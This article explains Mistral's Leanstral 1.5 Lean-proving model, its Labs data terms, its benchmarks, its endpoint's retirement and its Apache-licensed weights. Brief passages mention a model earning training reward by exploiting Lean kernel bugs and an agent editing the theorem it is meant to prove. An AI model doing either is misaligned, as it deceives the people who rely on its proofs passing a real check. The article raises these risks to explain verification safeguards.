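# Mistral's free release of Leanstral 1.5 and its promise of "proof abundance"

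## Machine-checked proofs and the release of Leanstral 1.5

Leanstral 1.5 is an artificial intelligence model that writes proofs that a computer can check. Its maker, the Paris company Mistral AI, announced it on 2 July 2026 under the slogan "Proof Abundance for All". Anyone with a Mistral account could send it problems over the internet for free until Mistral closed that service on 30 September 2026. Anyone can still download the model for free and run it on their own machines.

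The proofs are written in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant. A proof assistant is software in which people state theorems and write proofs, and a computer checks every step. A theorem can be about numbers or about a program, for instance that a certain function never crashes. Proving precise statements this way is called formal verification. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to Lean's reference manual. A slide deck from Lean (2026) reports more than 250,000 installations of its editor extension and more than 9,000 code repositories that depend on Lean.

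### How Lean checks a proof

If two things are both true, it does not matter in which order one lists them: from "p and q" follows "q and p". Lean's *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of the official tutorial, has a one-line proof of this. With a name added, it looks like this:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

Everything before the `:=` is the statement. The letters `p` and `q` stand for any two propositions, `∧` means "and", `h` is a name for the assumption that `p ∧ q` holds, and the conclusion `q ∧ p` comes after the last colon. The second line is the proof. `And.right h` extracts the fact that `q` holds from the assumption, `And.left h` extracts the fact that `p` holds, and `And.intro` joins two facts into an "and" in the order given.

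Programmers sort values into types, such as whole numbers or pieces of text, and a compiler can report an error when a function that should return a number returns text. Lean applies the same system to logic, treating a proposition as a type and its proofs as the values of that type. Checking a proof then means checking that an expression has the type that the statement requires. In the example, `And.right h` has type `q` and `And.left h` has type `p`, so the whole line has type `q ∧ p`, and Lean accepts it. Swapping the two halves would give the line type `p ∧ q`. Lean would reject that, even though `p ∧ q` is true under the assumption, because it is not the conclusion in the statement.

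Lean's kernel, a small program that only checks finished proofs, decides whether a proof is accepted. Serious proofs run to thousands of lines, and few people write them out in the bare form above. They use tactics, which are small programs that search for a proof or assemble one. Every tactic must produce a complete proof in the bare form for the kernel to check, so a bug in a tactic does not let a false theorem through, as Lean's reference manual explains. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala on this design, known as the de Bruijn criterion, which lets one believe a proof by relying on the checker, however the proof was found. Several people have written independent kernels for Lean, and a reader can run a proof through more than one.

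Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether a language model or some other search method found it, so a proof can be worth having even if nobody trusts its author. If a model that sometimes makes things up wrote a long proof in ordinary prose, an expert would need to read every line. With a Lean proof, the reader can run the check instead. The most striking case so far came in August 2026, when Claude, a model from the rival company Anthropic, worked largely autonomously for eleven days on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof took up 129 pages, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Readers can accept Claude's version without retracing its eleven days of reasoning.

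Readers still have to know what a proof assumes. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof or declare an axiom, a statement that Lean then takes as given. The tutorial chapter demonstrates the danger with a false axiom, from which a proof that 1 = 0 follows in one line. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes. Three standard axioms are harmless, and anything else on the list needs an explanation. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude's proof uses only those three and contains no `sorry`.

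Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or are meant to mislead. It puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious group. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called comparator. The reader writes the statement in a safe place, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sealed-off environment. It then checks with the kernel that the proof is valid and proves the reader's statement, not an altered version.

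The kernel itself can also have bugs. Less than four weeks after the Leanstral 1.5 announcement, Lean (2026) issued a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even under comparator. In September, the release notes from Lean (2026) described three more ways to produce a false proof, which a researcher at OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. All three required deliberately constructed input. Such bugs pose little risk to someone who asks a model for a lemma and gets back readable Lean code. They matter more for prize competitions, and arguably for training, where a model is rewarded for getting proofs accepted and could earn that reward by exploiting a bug in the checker.

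### A valid proof of the wrong statement

None of these checks establishes whether the statement is the one somebody wanted. Lean's guide treats "does the theorem have a valid proof" and "what does the theorem statement mean" as separate questions, and the kernel checks only the proof. A specification, the precise statement of what a program should do, can be too weak without anyone noticing. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that requirement, and Lean will accept the proof.

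The model's download page, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, includes a sample answer in which the model defines a counter. A comment describes a counter that "can only increment by 1 (no decrement, no shortcuts)", but the definition below it has an extra rule that allows the counter to double, so it can jump from 5 to 10. Lean accepts this definition, and a theorem about it could be valid and still concern the wrong counter.

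Later in the same answer, the model defines a simpler counter whose only rule leads from n to n + 1. The model then states a lemma that a single transition leads from 0 to every positive number, and remarks that the proof is now trivial. The lemma is false, because getting from 0 to 2 takes two transitions. The kernel would catch this mistake, since every attempted proof would fail. The model had no access to Lean in that exchange, so the sample is weak evidence about its quality in normal use. But access to Lean would have exposed only the false lemma. A person would still have to compare the definition with the intention to notice the doubling rule.

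A further difficulty with programs is that proofs often cover only some of the code. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes tests on lean-zip, a program for ZIP archives with proofs in Lean. The tests showed that a crafted file could disable the program. The fault was in the code that reads the archive's headers, which the proofs did not cover.

How much this matters depends on who writes the statement. If a mathematician writes it and the model supplies only the proof, the reader only has to check the short statement. Mistral also offers Leanstral 1.5 for autoformalization, in which the model translates ordinary mathematics or requirements into formal statements. The kernel cannot check whether those statements match the originals.

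### The model

Leanstral 1.5 reads and writes text in tokens, which are typically short words or pieces of words. Its weights, also called parameters, are the 119 billion numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model on suitable machines. The model uses only about 6.5 billion parameters for any one token. These are called its active parameters, and their number largely determines how much computation the model takes to run. An endpoint is a web address through which programs send requests to a model on its maker's computers.

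The gap between 119 and 6.5 billion parameters comes from a mixture-of-experts design. The model contains 128 blocks of weights, called experts, and uses 4 of them for each token, along with some other parts that work on every token. Mistral AI's announcement, *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), lists 6 billion active parameters, which looks like a rounding down of the 6.5 billion in the company's model card, also titled *Leanstral 1.5*. The figure of 8 billion sometimes given for the parent model includes the layers that turn text into numbers and back.

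That parent is Mistral Small 4, a general-purpose model for chat, reasoning and programming with the same total size and the same 128 experts (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, 2026). Its weights are a 242-gigabyte download, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on the day of its release (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Mistral Small 4*). Mistral trained the first Leanstral as a Lean specialist within the Small 4 family, then built Leanstral 1.5 on it. The newer model accepts images and inherits the family's context of 256,000 tokens, the amount of text it can take into account at once, although Mistral recommends staying at or below 200,000.

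### Why sources give both June and July

The dates come from Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026), the model cards and the announcement. In these documents, "retired" refers to Mistral's hosted endpoint, and "deprecated" means the company has marked an endpoint for removal.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March | Mistral releases Mistral Small 4 and the first Leanstral |
| 30 June | Mistral retires the first Leanstral's endpoint; the changelog entry and model card for Leanstral 1.5 bear this date |
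| 2 July | Mistral publishes the announcement of Leanstral 1.5 |
| 29 September | Mistral marks the Leanstral 1.5 endpoint as deprecated |
| 30 September | Mistral retires the Leanstral 1.5 endpoint |

Mistral AI dated Leanstral 1.5 to June in its documentation, but its blog feed (Mistral AI, 2026) shows that it published the announcement, with the words "Today, we are releasing", at 13:55 GMT on 2 July. The two-day gap probably arose because the new endpoint had to be available when the old one was retired, whether or not the blog post was ready. The older model's card, Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026), gives 30 June as the retirement date and Leanstral 1.5 as the replacement.

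The hosted versions were short-lived. The first Leanstral's endpoint lasted 106 days and its successor's 92.

### What Mistral released

People use the name Leanstral 1.5 for both the hosted service and the weights, but "free" means something different for each. The hosted service was a Labs model, Mistral's category for free, experimental hosted models that it may change or withdraw. The weights are released under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, and closing the service did not affect the copies people already had. *AIProver* (2026), an October paper on translating research mathematics into Lean, describes a system that builds on Leanstral 1.5 with further training and runs on local graphics processors instead of Mistral's servers.

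During training, Mistral used its own version of SafeVerify, a proof-checking tool. The original tool takes two compiled Lean files, a target with the statements to prove and a submission with the proofs. It runs both through the kernel again, checks that each statement in the submission matches the one in the target, and allows only the three standard axioms. In the announcement, Mistral specifies an Apache licence for the model but no licence for its version of SafeVerify.

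Mistral also published FLTEval, a benchmark built from changes that contributors proposed to a shared Lean repository for Fermat's Last Theorem. It tests proof engineering, the work of writing, repairing and maintaining proofs in a large existing codebase. With one attempt per task, Leanstral 1.5 scores 28.9, compared with 21.9 for the first Leanstral. Mistral describes the benchmark as fully open source, again without naming a licence in the announcement.

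When Mistral AI launched the first Leanstral in the spring, it said it would release the FLTEval benchmark and a technical report on how it trained the model. It released the benchmark with the July announcement, which summarised the training in a few paragraphs. A separate Mistral document titled *Leanstral* was in circulation by September, since *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026), a paper on tools for theorem-proving agents, cites it.

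## The argument behind "proof abundance"

In the July announcement, the phrase "Proof Abundance for All" appears only in the title, and Mistral AI never defines it. The closest it comes is its claim that the new model makes formal verification "more powerful and accessible than ever".

The reasoning is easier to find in the March announcement of the first Leanstral, where Mistral named human review as the bottleneck for machine-written code and mathematics. A model can write a thousand lines in minutes, but someone with the right expertise still has to read them. Mistral proposed an agent that writes a program and also proves that it meets a strict specification. People would then state what they want instead of debugging the machine's code.

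Put together, the two announcements suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Proofs have been scarce because the experts who can write them are few and expensive.
2. A language model can now do the experts' work.
3. Lean checks every proof, so nobody has to trust the model.
4. A small model with free access and open weights puts this within everyone's reach.

The words "for all" depend entirely on the free model. The rest of the argument would work just as well for an expensive one.

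### What proofs used to cost

The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the rest of the machine (no relation to Lean's kernel). As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C. Proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in Isabelle, another proof assistant, as the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) recounts in *Prediction*. That is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of the program. Trustworthy Systems, the team behind seL4, gives a total of 25 person-years, which also includes design, documentation, programming and much new research. The proof covered only 7,500 lines of C and left out the assembly code and startup code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives a lower figure, about 3 person-years, for CompCert, a verified compiler.

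Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. He argues that for most software, bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and that users, not the developer, bear much of the cost of bugs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) likewise says that the need for "years of expert effort" has kept verification out of most real projects.

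*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists two obstacles besides labour: missing tools, and verified code that nobody adopts. Proving something about a program requires a mathematically precise account of what each expression in its language means. Older languages such as COBOL may lack one, and a cheap prover does not help with that.

Still, there is decent evidence that labour mattered a great deal. Some verification tools need no expert for each proof, because they settle a restricted class of logical questions automatically. Clark Barrett, co-creator of one such tool, cvc5, said in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that Amazon's production systems call it billions of times a day. A better test is becoming possible as proofs get cheaper. If price was the main obstacle, projects that had the tools but skipped verification should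 start verifying.

### Can a model replace the experts?

Large models can replace much of the human labour of formalising proofs. Claude took eleven days to produce a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic. A community project started by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been working towards the same goal since 2024.

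Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* offers a more direct comparison of labour. AI translated all 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq, another proof assistant, into Lean and verified the translation. People put in about 2 person-days, roughly 300 times less than the estimated 2.75 person-years by hand, although that estimate comes from a company that sells verification.

Both results came from frontier models, so they show that machines can do the work, but not that a model with 6.5 billion active parameters can. Mistral's own evidence for Leanstral 1.5 is benchmark scores and two case studies. A count of the model's proofs accepted by maintainers of large Lean projects, with the hours people spent on each, would be more convincing.

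### How far Lean's check replaces trust

In the March announcement Mistral called Lean "a perfect verifier". Kleppmann makes a similar point about proof checkers in general, adding that when the checker rejects a proof, the model has to try again. A user can therefore save money by running a cheap, unreliable model many times, and still trust a proof that passes.

"Perfect" is too strong, given the kernel bugs that came to light in July and September, but for software the bigger gap is in what lies outside the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, found while testing lean-zip. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on, and the proofs about lean-zip assumed that code was correct. One could find out how much trust the check replaces by collecting bugs found in verified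 programs and counting how many fall inside the part that the proofs cover.

### Who "all" could include

Mistral AI's model card listed the hosted version of Leanstral 1.5 at $0. But Mistral had never promised permanent free access. In March it had described the first Leanstral's endpoint as "free/near-free" and highly accessible "for a limited period". Since the end of September, the argument that proof abundance is for "all" has depended on the model's weights.

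Anyone may download those, but not everyone has a machine that can run them. In the Hacker News thread about Mistral AI's March launch, one commenter thought the first Leanstral would run on a common laptop. Another replied that only the most powerful MacBooks could manage it, and the first commenter conceded the point. Download counts would therefore be poor evidence of how widely the model is used. A better measure would be how many people outside well-funded companies and universities have produced proofs with it, and what they spent on hardware.

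### What Mistral promises mathematicians and engineers

Leanstral 1.5 is meant to help mathematicians work in real repositories, where a proof depends on many other files and can break when one of them changes. In training, the model edited files, ran commands and retrieved error messages from Lean, much as a developer would. Mistral says this prepares it to complete partial proofs and build the auxiliary lemmas they need.

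The March announcement includes a small example of such a repair. Someone on a question-and-answer site had a script that stopped compiling under a new version of Lean. It contained the line `def T2 := List Bool`, which makes `T2` a name for lists of true-or-false values. The tactic `rw`, which replaces an expression with an equal one, failed to match a pattern because it did not expand `T2` to its definition. Leanstral recreated the problem, found the cause and suggested replacing `def` with `abbrev`, which creates a name that `rw` can expand. The fix is useful, but a one-word change to a short script is weak evidence of how Leanstral would handle a break that runs through hundreds of files.

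Mistral envisions engineers stating what they want and leaving the rest to the machine. In its demonstration, Leanstral translated the definition of a small teaching language from Rocq into Lean, then proved a theorem about a program in that language. The program is a single assignment that adds 2 to a variable X, and the theorem is that if X is n beforehand, it is n + 2 afterwards. This is far smaller than 8,700 lines of C, and the model received the theorem statement in Rocq.

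The July announcement departs from this division of labour. When Leanstral 1.5 searched open-source code for bugs, no engineer stated what the code was meant to do. The model inferred this from the code itself, so a failed property could mean either a bug in the program or a bad guess about its purpose.

### Kleppmann's prediction

Kleppmann published his post on 8 December 2025, three months before the first Leanstral. He predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, for much the same reasons Mistral gives: proofs would become far cheaper, people would want assurance about AI-written code without reading it, and a strict checker would make up for an unreliable model. At the time a specialist still had to guide the process, but he expected full automation within a few years. His argument does not depend on a free or open model, since verification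 could become mainstream through paid services alone.

Kleppmann is also more explicit than Mistral about what remains hard. He argues that once machines write the proofs, the challenge will be getting the specification right. He thinks this is still progress, since writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof by hand. AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and he considers the risk of losing meaning in translation manageable. Leanstral 1.5's sample answer, with its counter that could double, is an example of that risk.

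Some readers were less optimistic. When evakhoury (2025) posted the prediction to Hacker News under the title *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, it drew more than 400 comments. One commenter, joegibbs, argued that fewer people could understand a formal specification than could write the code. This does not contradict Kleppmann, who compares writing a specification with writing a proof. A specification can be easier to write than a proof but still harder than the program for most programmers.

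Another commenter, ookdatnog, gave sorting as an example of a short specification. The output must contain the same elements as the input, and each element must be smaller than the next. Requiring the same elements rules out a program that always returns an empty list. But "smaller than" should be "smaller than or equal to". As written, no ordering of the list 3, 3 satisfies the specification, so no program can meet it. An attempted proof would at least expose this mistake.

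Another objection in evakhoury's thread, from the user Analemma_, is that verification needs fixed requirements, while real requirements change constantly and AI will make them change faster. A model can redo a proof after every change, which answers part of the objection, but somebody still has to revise the specification and check it.

The user lawrpaulson doubted that language models would contribute much soon, because there was too little material for them to learn from. That doubt now looks outdated, since Anthropic reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries by October 2026. But lawrpaulson also expected verification to start with algorithms and infrastructure rather than applications with vague requirements, and software libraries fit that expectation well.

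By November 2026, Latent Space had named four companies offering AI-based verification: Harmonic, Theorem, Axiom Math and &Truth. *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, by the researcher Alcides Fonseca, adds SF-Tensor, which is describing Nvidia's low-level language for graphics processors in Lean so that it can prove programs for those chips correct. These companies are good evidence that investors and founders share Kleppmann's view, but much weaker evidence that ordinary engineers have changed how they work. That gap matters because Kleppmann suspected that culture would soon be the main obstacle.

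### How people received Leanstral

The March launch drew 724 points and 177 comments on Hacker News within two days. Much of the praise was for its openness. The user kimsant was delighted that Europeans were giving away what American investors had planned to sell at a 90% margin. Another user, rothific, found that Mistral's models lagged behind the best but valued having more companies work on alignment, or making models behave as intended.

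The main complaint was about quality. The user jasonjmcghee pointed out that a model trained specifically for Lean did significantly worse than Claude Opus, a general model, and thought Opus was worth about six times the price. The figures in the March announcement support this. On FLTEval, Mistral's repository benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 39.6 at a cost of $1,650, while Leanstral scored 31.9 for $290 with 16 attempts per task. Going from 8 attempts to 16 had doubled Leanstral's cost but added only 0.9 points, so more attempts were not going to close the gap.

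Leanstral 1.5 scores 43.2 with 8 attempts, higher than the same version of Opus and, according to Mistral, at a seventh of the cost, but it still scores well below Opus with one attempt. The July announcement lists the first Leanstral's score with 8 attempts as 31.9, but the March table lists 31.0 for 8 attempts and 31.9 for 16. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

The user DarkNova6 was unsure how far to trust such benchmarks, and the July results give some grounds for caution. Mistral reports that Leanstral 1.5 "saturates" miniF2F, a set of school and olympiad problems, with a score of 100%. That is an achievement, but miniF2F can no longer show whether a later model is better. Overfitting, where a model does well because it has learned the particular test, is also hard to rule out. The problems in PutnamBench come from a public competition, and Mistral's announcement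 describes no check that their solutions were kept out of the training data. FLTEval is far from saturated, but Mistral designed it and ran the comparisons.

The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks* repeats the scores and lists Mistral as its only source. It calls the bug search a "hands-on test", although Mistral ran it. The article also notes that the closed-source Aleph Prover does better on PutnamBench. Mistral acknowledges this but says Aleph costs $54–68 per problem, compared with about $4 for Leanstral 1.5.

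In the March thread, a programmer called drdaeman asked whether the model was directly useful to someone who writes Go and doesn't know Lean. TimTheTinker supposed that an agent would write the Lean specification, but asked how anyone could tell it was right without human review. Another user, naasking, replied that a specification is shorter than the code, so there is at least less to read.

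## Free access through Mistral Labs: what users got and gave

Users of the free hosted Leanstral 1.5 needed only an account and a few minutes in a terminal, with no special hardware. In exchange, the rules of Mistral's Labs program let the company train its models on what users sent and the answers they got back.

### Setting up the Lean agent

Mistral recommended using the model through Vibe, its coding agent, which runs in a terminal, reads and edits the files of a project and sends requests to a model. On the download page, Mistral AI told newcomers to create an account and noted that the free plan was enough. They then switched on "Enable Labs models" in the account's privacy settings and created an API key, a secret code that identifies the account behind each request. The rest took a handful of commands:

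```
uv tool install mistral-vibe    # install Vibe
vibe --setup                    # enter the API key
vibe                            # open Vibe
/leanstall                      # typed inside Vibe: add the Lean agent
exit
vibe --agent lean               # start the Lean agent
```

The first line uses uv, an installer for Python programs. Mistral advised running the last line from the folder of an existing Lean project. People who already had the first Leanstral could skip these steps, since their installation should have switched to the new model automatically.

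An agent in Vibe is mostly a set of instructions and limits. In Mistral's sample configuration for people running their own copy of the model, the Lean agent has instructions for Lean work, a high reasoning setting and up to 20 minutes for each command. When the conversation reaches 168,000 tokens, Vibe condenses it to make room. Mistral also recommended an add-on, Lean LSP MCP, which lets the agent get errors and unfinished goals from Lean as it works.

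Mistral encouraged users to let the agent work for hours. They could skip approving each change by adding `--yolo` to the last command, an option Mistral marked "be careful!" Caution is especially important with Lean because an agent that can edit any file can also alter the theorem it is supposed to prove.

In its July announcement, Mistral AI listed much the same commands but mentioned neither the Labs setting nor the Labs program. It also called the endpoint `leanstral-1-5`, while the documentation lists only `labs-leanstral-1-5`, so the shorter name was either an unlisted alias or a slip. Under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, every experimental Labs model has the `labs-` prefix, and production models' names lack it. A developer who had read only the announcement therefore had no hint that the endpoint was experimental.

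Mistral's launch-day model card lists the price as $0 but gives no limit on requests per minute or tokens per month. One of Mistral's showcase proofs, about the running time of a data structure, took more than 2.7 million tokens, so a free account with a small monthly allowance could not have repeated it.

### What Labs is for

According to its *Labs* documentation page, Mistral opens its Labs models to developers and the wider community so that they can try them and give feedback, "allowing us to iterate faster and improve them". Mistral asks for comments on Discord and Reddit and says the models are available for a limited time.

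Most of the program's rules follow from that purpose. Mistral advises against using Labs models in production. It may change the model behind a name without announcing it. It promises one month's notice before withdrawing a Labs model, compared with six months for a production model.

Silent updates do not affect proofs that Lean has already accepted, but they make the model's performance harder to measure. If a researcher had tested the endpoint in July and September and got different scores, she could not have known whether the model had changed or the difference was due to chance.

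User sessions could also be valuable training material for Mistral. A session that ends in an accepted proof provides a worked example that Lean has already checked, and a failed session provides a new hard problem. Whether Mistral has used sessions this way is unknown. Its July description of how it trained Leanstral 1.5 did not mention sessions from users of the first Leanstral.

### The terms on data

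Mistral's commercial terms contain the fullest statement of the exchange. ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, captured a version on 11 May 2026, seven weeks before the release, and reproduces the Labs clause in full in *Labs Models Training Opt-Out Carve-Out*. The clause allows Mistral to train on inputs and outputs from Labs models unless the customer has activated zero data retention, a setting under which Mistral does not store them. Opt-outs for other Mistral products do not apply to Labs models. Under the clause, customers who object to training should "not use Labs Models".

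A second clause from the same version, in ConductAtlas' *Training Data License and Opt-Out Carve-Outs*, sets out what Mistral receives. Mistral promises not to train on commercial customers' data, with five exceptions, one of which is using a Labs model. For data under an exception, the customer grants Mistral a non-exclusive, "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide" licence for training only. The customer therefore keeps the code, and this clause gives Mistral no right to publish it. But the customer cannot revoke the licence, which continues after the account closes and remains in force now that the endpoint is gone.

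These terms were stricter than the ones for Mistral's other services, including the free ones. The table combines the Labs clause with the company's help page, Mistral AI's *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?*

| Service | How a user keeps data out of training |
|---|---|
| Vibe, ordinary plans | Opt out |
| Vibe, Enterprise plan | Nothing to do; training is off by default |
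| Mistral Studio, free mode | Opt out |
| Mistral Studio, pay-as-you-go | Opt out |
| Labs models | Activate zero data retention |

Users of Studio, Mistral's platform for developers, could opt out of training and still use the free mode, so Mistral does not demand data for everything it gives away. The table also shows that opting out of training in Vibe did not cover Leanstral. Because people ran Leanstral inside Vibe, they might well have assumed that it did.

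Unlike the contract, Mistral's lifecycle policy does not mention zero data retention. It states that Labs models "Don't support data collection opt-out." Both documents can be right if Mistral treats zero data retention as a storage setting rather than an opt-out, but a developer who read only the documentation would have concluded that they could not refuse data collection. Neither the policy nor the Labs clause explains whether a free account could activate the setting. Because the contract is the binding document, zero data retention probably did let customers who could get it avoid data collection.

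Mistral changed the terms on 5 August, five weeks after the release. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* (2026), the new version extends the Labs rules to "Preview Models" and adds "access to data" and "coding environment" to the definition of customer data. The second change is relevant to an agent that works inside a user's project, though the old definition may already have covered the files the agent sent.

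The August summary describes training as unavoidable for anyone who uses a Labs or Preview model. ConductAtlas labels the summary as machine-written and not read by a person, so it is weaker evidence than the clauses quoted from May. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*, a page on the version of 25 September, gives zero data retention as the way to prevent training, as the May clauses did, so the exemption most likely survived and the August summary missed it.

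Customers who disliked the August terms could object to a material change within 30 days and stay on the old terms for up to a year. The September version removed that right. For most changes, a customer who objects now has to stop using the service before the change takes effect.

### An engineer with unpublished code

Suppose an engineer at a payments company has written a Lean function that splits a bill among several people, and she wants a proof that the shares always add up to the total. The company has never published the code. In July, she opens the Lean agent in the project folder and asks for the proof.

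To find it, the agent reads more than the one function. It may also need the file that defines amounts of money, the rounding rules and perhaps a test that names a client. It sends what it reads, along with Lean's error messages, to Mistral's endpoint, which returns a proof. Under the May terms, Mistral may train on all of it, including the proof. The company opted out of training for Studio a year ago, but that opt-out doesn't apply here. Only active zero data retention would have prevented Mistral from training on this data.

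The practical damage may be small, because code that splits a bill is hardly a secret and Mistral has no licence to show it to anyone. A later model could still reproduce a distinctive passage for somebody else, which would matter more for a trading algorithm. Sessions with failed proofs could be the most sensitive, since they may document a bug the company has not fixed yet. The engineer may also have a problem with her employer, because she has granted a permanent licence to code she had no right to license.

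She could have sent less. Part of her problem comes down to a fact about whole numbers, that dividing n by k and then putting the quotient and the remainder back together gives n again:

```lean
theorem shares (n k : Nat) : k * (n / k) + n % k = n
```

An engineer can give Leanstral a textbook arithmetic problem without revealing anything about her company, but someone must first work out that she needs that fact and then connect it to the real code. Mistral built Leanstral to do that kind of work inside a repository, so removing the context gives up much of what the model is good at. A company that needs both context and secrecy would have to run the weights on its own machines.

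By comparison, a contributor to a public Lean library gave up very little under the data terms, because that code was already online for any company to read.

### Professional use only

The Labs clause from May also reserves Labs models for commercial customers and "professional use only", which fits badly with the slogan "Proof Abundance for All". Commercial customers did not have to pay, because the same terms cover free subscriptions. A freelance programmer or a university mathematician would qualify fairly easily, but a retired engineer who proves theorems at weekends would not. It is unclear whether a student would.

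Mistral's setup instructions require users to have an account and choose a setting, but not to show that they work for a business. Many hobbyists could therefore have used the model, although the contract did not allow it.

Before August, Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union* and its *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* both allowed personal users to use Studio in general. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Terms of Service* (2026), another machine-written summary, reports that from 5 August consumers outside Europe could no longer use Studio or send requests through Mistral's API under the consumer terms. Mistral had reserved both for business customers.

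On its help page about training data, Mistral says its mission is to make AI "accessible to all". The hosted model served that mission by being free and by helping people whose machines could not run the weights. But its terms excluded amateurs, so it was not open to all. Mistral may have had good reasons, such as the extra duties that consumer law places on companies that train on personal data, but it gives none in the clause. The licence on the weights does not exclude amateurs.

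### One day's notice

Mistral AI promises a month's notice in its policy, but it announced the endpoint's retirement in its changelog only on 29 September, the day before it took effect.

By Mistral's own dates, it formally announced the model's retirement one day before the retirement took effect. The later model card gives 29 September as the date of deprecation, and Mistral's policy defines a deprecated model as one whose retirement it has announced. Mistral may have given an earlier warning. In mid-November, the changelog's release entry for 30 June included the sentence "This model will be retired on September 30, 2026." If Mistral wrote that at the release, attentive users had three months to prepare. But a company can edit old entries, and the deprecation date suggests that Mistral added the sentence later, as does the launch-day model card, which shows no retirement date.

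Two other records add little. In late August the legal section of Mistral AI's website listed Leanstral 1.5 as active with no retirement date, but it still listed the first Leanstral the same way eight weeks after that endpoint had closed. Releasebot's *Mistral Release Notes*, a page that tracks software updates, first recorded the deprecation on 30 September, the last day of service. Its date for the notice, 28 September, is weak evidence that users got an extra day's warning, because Releasebot also dates the preview of Mistral Large 4 a day earlier than Mistral does.

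Leanstral users fared worse than others affected by the same changelog entry. Mistral gave users of GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 32 days and a replacement at the same price. Users of OCR 4.0, which reads text from images, got one day, but its replacement cost the same and had been available since July. Mistral named no replacement for Leanstral 1.5, though in June it had directed users of the first Leanstral to its successor.

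Requests to a retired model fail with a 404 ("not found") error. A team that ran the hosted model every night to repair broken proofs would have had one day to find a replacement, though Mistral had warned against relying on Labs models in this way. Proofs that users had already obtained remained valid.

Users had little prospect of compensation. Mistral's terms of 25 September, as quoted by ConductAtlas, provide its products "as is" and cap each side's liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, which is zero for someone who paid nothing.

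Mistral gave no reason for the closure in the changelog. It could have kept the endpoint and started charging for it, as it did in January with the coding model Devstral 2, seven weeks after that model's release. Perhaps too few people used Leanstral to justify a paid service, or Mistral wanted the computing power for Mistral Large 4, whose preview opened six days later, but no public evidence confirms either explanation.

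### What is available in December 2026

Mistral no longer offers a free hosted Leanstral, but its documentation is partly out of date. On 23 November the model card still described Leanstral 1.5 as "being phased out", and the download page still has the steps for enabling Labs models. That page also advises people to use Mistral's API if the model performs poorly on their own machines, but the API no longer offers Leanstral.

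Opper's *Labs Leanstral 1.5.1*, a product page from a company that resells access to many models, describes a point release that replaces the original 1.5 endpoint. But the page mentions only unspecified "refinements", and Opper has no working connection to the new version. Neither Mistral's changelog nor its list of Labs models includes a 1.5.1. Mistral may have made an unannounced update that Opper listed under a new name, but a vendor's page alone doesn't establish that a successor exists.

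The closest alternative that Mistral hosts is Mistral Large 4, a general model with a trillion parameters. Mistral reports that it is better than earlier models at mathematics, including formal reasoning, but has not presented it as a replacement for Leanstral. It costs $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, according to the November release notes. Mistral plans to build specialised models on top of it, which could include a new Lean model. For now, anyone who wants to use Leanstral 1.5 has to run the weights or find another company that does.

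## The Apache 2.0 weights and what it takes to run them

Mistral released the weights of Leanstral 1.5 under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone may use the model for any purpose, change it, pass on copies and charge for services built on it, without paying Mistral or asking permission. The weights take up about 119 GB, and Mistral's instructions for running the model split them across four GPUs, the graphics processors that run most AI models. Renting four suitable GPUs cost about $11 an hour in October 2026.

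### What the licence allows and requires

Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence, so people who change the work do not have to publish their changes. Sinclair writes in *Licence Profile* that it rests on similar principles to the BSD and MIT licences, but has a more developed copyright licence and also covers patents. The copyright licence is perpetual and irrevocable, so if Mistral took the files down, people who already had a copy could go on using and sharing it.

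Anyone who passes on a copy of the model must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and any NOTICE file, and document significant changes, according to getstack.dev's *apache 2.0*, a summary for developers. These duties do not apply to a mathematician who runs the model at home or a company that runs a modified version on its own servers. The licence also puts no conditions on the proofs that the model writes.

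A converted version by a user called sahilchachra is a good example of redistribution. *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B BF16* explains that the conversion changes the number format of the weights, that the original licence still applies, and that Mistral has no connection with the project. The last point is relevant because Apache 2.0 does not let people use Mistral's trademarks, except to describe where the work came from.

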